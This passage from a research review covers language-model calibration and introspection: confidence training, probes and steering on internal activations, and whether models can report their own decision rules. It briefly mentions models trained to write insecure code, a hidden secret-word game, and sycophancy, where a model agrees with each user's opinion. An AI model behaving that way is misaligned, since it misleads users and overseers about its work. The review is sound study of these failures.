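On HotpotQA, the second model judged the first model's answers almost as well as the specially trained model judged its own, so good calibration there doesn't require privileged access. The gap was wider on unfamiliar datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that the trained model may benefit from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge, which would be a form of privileged access. They also suggest that reasoning aloud about uncertainty may help, or that the model may have learned a more robust skill because its accuracy kept changing during training. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

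### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang and colleagues found that this limits Damani and colleagues' method, because models start out stating high confidence nearly every time. Wang's team shows mathematically that the training signal for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model writes it. If a model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 replies, it gets very little signal to move towards 40%, even when 40% would be right.

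Training Qwen3-8B on maths with the Brier penalty lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model shifted between a few confidence values that it used often, which corrected its average confidence but did not help users find its mistakes. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' model did learn to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones on HotpotQA, but missing paragraphs may have given it an unusually clear sign of which questions it would fail.

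Wang and colleagues train the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 answers to each question and set the target for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. They then select equal numbers of answers for each target, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't practise its own mistakes. Across 16 benchmarks, this first stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods.

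### Accuracy near the training data, agreement elsewhere

Better scores don't show what a model has learned to track. Yax and colleagues investigated this by testing ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The questions came in five versions, with four or ten options. The models had to predict their accuracy before answering, so they couldn't base the prediction on an answer they had already written.

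Multiple-choice questions allow exact measurements. Yax and colleagues defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also measured how concentrated its probabilities were. For $M$ options and entropy $H$, their measure is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model with high consistency would nearly always repeat its answer, so consistency is an exact counterpart of sample agreement.

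Researchers trained a copy of each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict the original model's accuracy. Before training, the models' written confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions (correlation 0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from reading a probe instead of the model's words. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so the method was useful for studying what models learn but not for making a better chatbot.

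All the test questions came from categories that the researchers had left out of training. In science and medicine, these were whole subjects, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. In arithmetic, they were calculations whose difficulty fell between levels the model had seen. This made a difference in the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
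|---|---|---|
| Medicine, unfamiliar subjects | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar to training | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models mostly followed the same pattern. On arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy more closely than it tracked consistency. On science and medicine, it tracked consistency more closely, even though the researchers had trained the models to predict accuracy.

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset to check whether models simply find it easier to recognise their mistakes in arithmetic. The stated confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. For models trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. The subject alone can't explain why confidence tracked accuracy, because the same arithmetic questions produced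 different results after different training.

The researchers measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

Models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. When Yax and colleagues attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but mostly failed to track accuracy. They suggest that a model predicts consistency from its own state, but learns its accuracy on familiar topics from examples, much as an outside observer would.

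### Errors that a model makes consistently

A model that relies on consistency will miss the mistakes it always repeats. Suppose it gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, because the formula depends only on how the probability is spread across the options, not on which option is correct.

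On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy when its actual accuracy was close to zero, because it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the score for guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Uncertainty alone justifies a prediction of about 25%. A lower prediction would require evidence that the model's top answer was wrong, and the model could have used that evidence to choose another answer.

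Yax and colleagues argue that models may be unable to detect such errors themselves. Training data contain falsehoods, and a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. Agreement among sampled answers showed the same weakness in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test.

Confidence based on consistency can still be well calibrated, for instance if a model states 80% confidence in every answer it gives consistently and 80% of those answers are right. But if only half of its consistent answers are right in a new field, the same 80% is badly overconfident, and measuring consistency would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

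These results come from small, compressed models answering without written reasoning. A larger model that can work through a problem might find a contradiction that it would miss in a single quick prediction.

### A preregistered failure with Gemma 3 4B

The choice of training examples can determine whether a model learns to express doubt at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli registered the method and the rules for judging it before collecting the results, which made it harder to present a failure as a success.

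Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the confidence Gemma should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching Gemma false answers, Cacioli kept only the questions on which its most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including all those Gemma never got right. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had a target confidence of 95%.

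After training, Gemma's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and it stated near-maximum confidence even more often. The training included so few examples of low confidence that Gemma could do well by writing 95% every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, as an exploratory test outside the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions. But Gemma now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so both confidence levels were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points.

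Cacioli describes this as compressing the self-consistency of ten samples into one statement, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the original ten-sample signal. However, that signal counts how many answers are correct rather than how many agree. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, the answers agree perfectly but the target is 5%. Producing the targets therefore requires an answer key, which a user with ten ungraded answers would not have. The AUROC is so high because the signal is calculated from answers that have already been graded.

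The answer key also explains how this training could teach Gemma to doubt some of its consistent errors, at least on questions like those in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training, AUROC was only 0.616. That fits Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of one's accuracy transfers poorly, though other differences between the tests could also explain the low score.

The exploratory version lost 7.5 points of trivia accuracy, about as much as the filtered version, so training on wrong answers is unlikely to be the main cause. Cacioli used one model and one training run, and the successful version still needs a registered replication.

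### The case for training on self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency more generally. Their term covers more than repeating an answer. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when responses are compared. For example, a model might agree with one user that a policy is good and with another that it is bad. Each reply may look reasonable alone, but together they show that the model is following the user's opinion.

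They propose giving a score, $\phi$, to a group of prompts and responses. For two prompts that differ only in the user's opinion, $\phi$ could be 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict. Training would raise this score while keeping the usual rewards for useful and correct responses. The same method can compare a model's reports about itself with its behavior.

Pres and colleagues treat calibration as one example. A model first states the probability $q$ that it will answer a question correctly, then answers $N$ times. With $a_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score compares $q$ with the success rate:

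$$\phi_{\text{cal}} = \text{score}\left(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right).$$

They acknowledge that this example needs an outside source of truth to mark the answers. Without one, the method could check only whether $q$ matched the agreement among the model's samples. A model that always gave the same false answer and stated 100% confidence would pass perfectly.

Damani and colleagues' results support the proposal less than they might seem to. Their method rewards one answer and one stated confidence at a time. The Brier penalty is lowest on average when that confidence matches the long-run success rate, so calibration doesn't strictly require comparing responses with one another, although more samples would make each target less noisy.

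Pres and colleagues also discuss how training for consistency could go wrong. A model might avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they would combine the training with rewards for helpfulness. It might also become too rigid on tasks where context should change the answer. They cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made deliberately flawed models more sycophantic, so the training can strengthen a fault as well as remove one.

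Their case is stronger for reports about behaviour. If a model says it would refuse one request but answer another, its responses to those requests show whether that is true, and training can use those responses without an answer key.

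## Experiments that train models to describe their own decision rules

Researchers can check whether a model refuses the requests it says it would refuse, but they usually can't check its explanation, because nobody knows what rule the network follows. Some researchers choose a rule themselves and train a model to follow it, using examples of decisions that never state the rule. When they ask the model for its rule, they know what the answer should be. If they drew the rule at random, the model can't have found it in human writing or guessed it from what most people prefer.

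### Randomly drawn preferences

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option $o$ had the higher score,

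$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, scaled to the attribute's range. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices for each character and no weights.

A model might not learn the planted weights exactly, so the researchers gave it 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained its decisions. These estimates were close to the planted weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models had to answer without stating which option they would choose, so they couldn't infer their preferences from a choice they had just written.

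The trained models' reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, so common sense can't explain the result. The training examples showed the models only what to choose, but the models learned something from them that they could report.

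Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These are close to the highest published figure for people describing their own weights, about 0.80, but the models had practised the task.

The training also improved the models' reports of weights that the researchers had not trained into them. To test this, the researchers had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

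This last result is useful but harder to interpret. A model's assumptions about Jean Valjean's breakfast come from common knowledge, so another model might guess the weights just as well, and the experiment did not test this. The training may also have clarified a confusing prompt, which asked "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that strongly favors quiet options could reasonably answer 90, because noise matters a lot, or −90, because more noise is worse. Accurate examples would teach it to use the minus sign, which would improve its later reports without improving its self-knowledge.

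### What a correlation of 0.5 means for a user

A correlation of 0.5 is good evidence that the reports contain information, but it leaves a lot of error. If the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, always guessing zero gives a typical error of about 58 points. Making the best use of a report that correlates at 0.5 reduces the typical error to about 50, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 38.

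The weights determine the line between choosing one option and choosing the other. For options $a$ and $b$, the model is exactly on that line when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,(a_i - b_i) = 0.$$

Suppose a model gives floor area a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 40, but reports 40 and 60. One condo is larger by 10% of the range, and the other is quieter by 12% of the range. The model will choose the larger one, because $60 \times 0.10 = 6$ is more than $40 \times 0.12 = 4.8$. A user who relies on the report will expect it to choose the quieter one, because $40 \times 0.10 = 4$ is less than $60 \times 0.12 = 7.2$. Each reported weight is off by only 20 points, much less than the typical error.

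For a pair of options that differ at random on all five attributes, the chance that the reported weights predict the model's choice is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the correlation. This gives 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 77% at 0.75, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of those pairs are easy because one option is far better by the model's standards. For a close decision, the reports would do worse than these figures.

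A high correlation can also hide errors that move the decision boundary. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the correlation would be perfect and the boundary would be in the right place, because only the ratios between weights matter. If it added 30 to every weight, the correlation would still be perfect, but a true weight of −20 would become 10, and the user would think the model liked something it disliked. However, noise in the researchers' own estimates of the weights will have lowered the published correlations a little.

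### Naming a trained tendency

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to have broader tendencies and found that the models could describe them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of those experiments. In the first, a model learned to prefer gambles to safe rewards, such as a 50% chance of a large sum over a smaller guaranteed one. In the second, it learned to write code with security holes. In the third, it played a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without saying the word itself.

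The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" After ordinary fine-tuning, the answers matched the trained tendency 100% of the time for gambling and 82% for insecure code. For the two secret words tested, the rates were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

These answers are much less precise than a list of weights. If a model reports that it prefers risk, a user learns which way its choices lean but not where they switch. For example, the user still couldn't tell whether the model would take a 40% chance of $100 over a certain $50.

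Bozoukov and colleagues also found that a simple change could produce the same answers. They left the network's weights alone and chose one list of numbers, intended to make the trained behaviour more likely, which they added to the network's activations for every prompt. The answers then fitted the tendency 100% of the time for gambling, 87% for insecure code, and 66% and 61% for the secret words.

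A constant push towards risk might make a model choose gambles and also make it more likely to write "risk" when asked to pick between "risk" and "safety". The model could then give a true answer without examining its choices. The published example questions are all about the model itself, so they can't show whether the same push would also make it say that other people prefer risk. Asking it about other people would be a simple and informative control. However, the push for gambling barely worked on questions about code, and the push for code barely worked on questions about gambling, so neither made the model's self-descriptions more accurate in general.

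### Stating an exact rule

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used rules with clear boundaries, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each prompt showed 32 short strings of words, each labelled true or false, and the model had to label one more. GPT-3 was unreliable at this until the researchers fine-tuned it. They then focused on ten types of rule for which the fine-tuned model labelled over 90% of new strings correctly, including strings designed to be misleading, such as one containing "fro g" for the rule "repeats the word 'frog'".

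GPT-3 now applied the rules well, but it gave no correct explanation of them in 200 attempts, even with the labelled examples still in the prompt. The researchers then trained it to explain nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten types and above 15% on only one. It did better when it only had to choose between a right and a wrong explanation. Before training on that task, it beat guessing on about half of the rules, and afterwards it beat guessing on nine.

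Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 wrote a correct explanation about 72% of the time on the three types of rule it applied best. This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the prompt contained enough labelled examples for anyone to work out the rule. GPT-4 could have explained the examples instead of its own method, and Sherburn and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

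Differences between the models and the tests may explain why GPT-3 failed and GPT-4o later succeeded. GPT-3 was an older model with no training as a chatbot, and extensive practice at writing only "True" or "False" may have made it worse at writing explanations. Its answers were also scored more strictly. If the rule was "contains 'ox' and 'frog'", an answer that mentioned only "frog" was marked wrong, whereas the correlation used to score GPT-4o gives credit for weights that are roughly right.

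There is also some doubt about which rules GPT-3 had learned. When the researchers left one kind of misleading string out of its training and then tested it on that kind, its accuracy sometimes fell below 90%. With one kind, accuracy stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules. GPT-3 may have been using rules close to, but not the same as, the intended ones. The researchers would have accepted an explanation of a different rule if it fitted GPT-3's behaviour, but GPT-3 didn't produce one.

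### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own answers. In one example, they had a model continue the sentence "Early in 1931, the". In a separate conversation, they presented the same prompt as a hypothetical and asked for the second character of what the model would have written. The model had to answer without first writing out the continuation. For other prompts, they asked whether the model would have chosen an even number, or whether it would have chosen the option that makes more money.

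Binder and colleagues trained models on 30,000 examples to predict their own behaviour, then tested them on kinds of task they hadn't practised. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

In the more important comparison, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own answers better by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. This is evidence that Llama has privileged access to information about its own behaviour.

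Llama has an advantage over GPT-4o because it can begin to compute its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then pick out the second character, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. GPT-4o has to imitate a different network. A near-copy of Llama could probably do the same as Llama, which is why Song and colleagues compared models with near-identical ones. Self-simulation also requires no knowledge of the rule behind an answer. A person can predict what she would order from a menu by imagining herself reading it, without knowing why she would choose that dish.

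Self-simulation could be very useful for finding a category boundary. A model could imagine a patient's blood pressure at 130, 125 and 120, predict its classification each time and report where the classification changed. Untrained models failed at this when Mayne and colleagues asked them for the smallest edit that would change their decision. The trained models did better on short answers, but they still struggled when a prediction depended on a long piece of writing, such as a story, and had difficulty predicting even the third word of an answer.

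### Descriptions that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour, so a description that was accurate when researchers collected it may be wrong by the time the model has learned to give it. *Introspective Coupling* uses this problem to test whether a model repeats what it learned about its old behaviour or describes its new behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, such as "Hint: A". If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. The researchers collected these explanations before training and never updated them. After training, the model might answer B whether or not it sees the hint. In that case, a model that has memorised the old explanation will say that removing the hint would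 change its answer, while one that describes its current behaviour will say that the answer would stay the same.

During training, the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's statement matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% for refusals, where the text around the request described the user's role. When the researchers removed the penalty, the behaviour changed much more, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

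The new behaviour might simply have been easier to describe. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This comparison is stricter than the one between Llama and GPT-4o because the copy and the changed model started as the same network.

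The explanations didn't have to come from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B's correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. When the researchers trained Qwen on Llama's explanations while holding its behaviour close to the original, it still described itself better than it described Llama, although the wrong explanations lowered its accuracy to 69%.

In another test, the researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but no explanations for them. Qwen correctly explained how the hint affected its answers 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions. A version of Qwen that hadn't learned the answers did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour.

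It is still unclear why this works. The researchers first suspected that the training explanations had to fit the model's current behaviour most of the time. In one experiment, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the explanations fit and disappeared at 60%. But faster training strengthened the effect even though it made the behaviour drift further from the old explanations, which should have weakened it. The effect also vanished when the researchers restricted training to small additions to the network. Each model practised only one kind of question about one kind of change, so these results don't show that it could describe its decisions in general.

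### Training on varied edits and testing on hints

*Would this change your answer?* covered a wider range of behaviour. An automated investigator looked through models' responses to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 explanations. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

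The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. They showed a model its own response and asked whether a particular edit would substantially change how often it behaved that way. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. They left out edits with effects between these thresholds, which are often the hardest to judge.

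To test a setting that was entirely absent from training, the researchers added hints to prompts and asked whether removing the hint would change the model's answer. In one version, a user gave an opinion before asking for a moral judgement. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue such as a professor's view. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates. The last column shows Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy when it read the same conversation and predicted, as an outsider, whether the answer would change.

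| Model and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The training transferred in every case, though sometimes only slightly. After training, Qwen3.5-397B still identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its judgement, and it nearly always said that its answer would have been the same. The small model made the opposite error on multiple choice, wrongly attributing its answer to the hint in 53% of the cases in which the hint made little difference.

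Opus did better in three of the four rows, even though it wasn't the model being described. On multiple choice, hints that pointed to the correct option often made no difference, because the model would have chosen that option anyway. Opus, or any outsider who knew the subject, could therefore treat a wrong answer as a clue that the hint had mattered. The trained models may have used the same clue. On the varied questions, an outsider trained on the same records did just as well.

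Other results on hints are inconsistent. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in a test with hints on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, while Li and colleagues found it with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model must learn its general habits before it can benefit from any private information. If the second explanation is right, a model trained on more varied questions would need more examples before an advantage appeared.

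Training models to explain the causes in their own words was less successful. When asked why it had given a moral judgement, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had mattered and 82% of the time when it hadn't. It had learned to give a plausible kind of explanation but rarely distinguished when it applied. On the varied behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict an edit's effect but misled strong models, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

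### The stored-knowledge objection

The main objection to this research is that a model may have learned facts about itself without consulting the process that makes its decisions. Training a model to choose quiet condos as Macbeth could change the network in two separate ways, one producing the choices and the other producing the statement "quiet matters to Macbeth". Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have had this effect, and Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility.

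A model's report of its decision weights can be accurate even if it comes from a separately stored fact, and a user who wants to know the weights may not care about the source. The source matters when the weights change. If later training reduces the weight the model gives to quiet, a report drawn from the decision process should change too, but a stored fact may become out of date. A check done before that training would then be weak evidence that the report is still accurate.

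*Introspective Coupling* gives some evidence against this objection, since the model's explanations followed behaviour that its training explanations didn't describe. But each question asked how the model would answer one particular prompt, so self-simulation could produce the right reply. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they don't accept that the network represents its own states. Successful self-simulation also wouldn't show that a model can state a general rule, such as how it weighs floor area against quiet.

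Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested the objection more directly by repeating the experiment with characters' preferences on open models. Qwen3 models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the planted weights well. At one point in a slower training run of that model, its choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in the run, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. Because a model can learn to choose consistently without learning to report its weights accurately, users can't infer good self-knowledge from consistent decisions.

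The researchers then measured how much each part of a small added network contributed to choosing and to reporting. If both tasks draw on the same stored preferences, the two patterns of contributions should be similar. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones, where 1 means that the patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The same layer mattered most for both tasks in the accurate models, while choosing depended most on a later layer in the others.

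This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the preferences that drive the choices, although 0.34 is far from complete overlap. However, Atkinson and colleagues built all 32 accurate models on the late version of the same network and all 32 inaccurate ones on the early version, so the similarity might reflect how long the network had trained rather than what makes a report accurate. Comparing accurate and inaccurate models built on the same version would help to separate these explanations.

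## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests can't fully show whether a self-report depends on the state it describes, because a model can generate an accurate report from common knowledge or stored facts about itself. With an open model, researchers can read and change the activations while the model generates its report.

### Reading a signal and changing it

At every layer, a network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, written $h$. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

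$$\text{reading} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using examples with known labels, such as whether the model's answer was right. If the probe then predicts the labels of new examples, the activations contain information about correctness.

Activation steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers choose a list of numbers $v$, called a direction, and add some multiple of it while the network runs:

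$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction is often the average activation when the model states high confidence minus the average when it states low confidence. If adding it to the model's activations raises the stated confidence and subtracting it has the opposite effect, the report depends on something along that direction.

A network can contain information that its reports never use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the reports depend on the information it finds. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from Gemma 3 27B's activations at some tokens where steering had no effect on the stated confidence. Steering can also mislead, because a direction that makes a model write larger numbers would raise its stated confidence even if the direction had nothing to do with uncertainty.

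### Accuracy and stated confidence in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. With a separate prompt, they had the model rate its chance of answering correctly without attempting the question, and they trained a second probe to predict that rating. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

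The researchers then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". On this view, the network contains a good estimate of its accuracy, but the stated number doesn't use it.

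The angle between the probes is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because two probes can be at right angles and still always agree. This would happen if each list of activations had only two numbers, the two were always equal, and each probe read a different one. The models' errors are better evidence. On maths problems, their stated confidence had calibration errors between 15 and 36 percentage points.

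The angle also depends on how researchers measure it. When Miao and Ungar calculated both directions as differences between average activations on the rating prompt, the similarity reached 0.26. Two random directions in a space this large would typically score about 0.02. When they asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with the rating. But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem may still have caused it.

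"Knowledge" may also be too strong a word. The accuracy probe was trained on graded answers, and its input was the model's activations from before it began to answer. The probe may therefore have learned from the grades which kinds of question the model gets wrong, instead of detecting an estimate the model had already made.

Miao and Ungar also steered the stated confidence. Llama's stated confidence on maths problems averaged 45% without steering, and steering could move the average to 18% or 86%. For each question, they then applied the amount of steering that should make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe's estimate. Calibration error on maths fell from 15 to 4 points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. This shows that the direction affects what the models write. But the information about accuracy came from the probe, so the researchers could have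 given users the probe's estimate directly.

Stated confidence loses more information in some models than in others. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time. Anyone with enough past results could correct for that by reading 93% as 70%, without looking inside the network. In Gemma 3 4B, however, Cacioli found that a probe had an AUROC of 0.837, while stated confidence had one of 0.554. Relabelling the stated numbers can't fix that, because they barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

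Training may be able to connect a model's activations to the confidence it states. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut Llama-3-8B's average overconfidence from 52 percentage points to about 5. The training mainly moved wrong answers from high to low confidence instead of lowering confidence in all answers. The researchers attribute this to a sharper link, late in the network, between the activations and the stated number.

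### What the stated number depends on

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives more direct evidence that a confidence report uses an internal state. Each prompt contained a question, Gemma 3 27B's own answer, and then a request for its confidence. The researchers copied the activations at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying activations between two high-confidence trials had no such effect.

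The model therefore seems to assess its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, then look up that assessment when it writes the number. To test this, the researchers stopped the last token of a short prompt from reading the line break. The stated number changed in about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% when they stopped that token from reading the question and answer directly. The number usually stayed the same even when the line break was blocked, so the model must also have other ways to produce a rating.

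The assessment reflected more than the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

A model's internal assessment of its answer isn't necessarily about correctness. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered, before any prompt asked whether it wanted to stand by the answer. A probe for that later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Before the model answered, the decision probe scored only 0.68, so much of the signal appeared after it answered.

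Kumaran then took the direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. This supports the behavioural finding that stated confidence partly reflects how likely a model is to stand by its answer.

These results also suggest that models don't always have good hidden knowledge of their errors. The correctness probe did about as well as Kumaran could by combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. In this case, there was little extra information about correctness that could have improved the model's reports.

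Neither study establishes privileged access, since an outsider reading the same answer might form a similar assessment.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence when it is wrong. They mainly used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Instead of waiting for the rating, the researchers measured how strongly the network favoured high numbers over low ones, using the scores it gives to possible next tokens:

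$$L = \text{mean score}(70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99) - \text{mean score}(0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30).$$

The researchers then replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one. In one group of cases, this made the model much less confident, and they traced which connections in the network produced the difference in confidence. Just 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of it. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

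In a control experiment on Qwen, this circuit seemed to respond to whether the answer was the one the model gave, not whether it was true. This suggests that the circuit does not specifically hide the model's doubts about wrong answers. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", a paraphrase, "political leader", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", or an unrelated phrase, "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered $L$ by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7. The result fits Kumaran's account of stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer.

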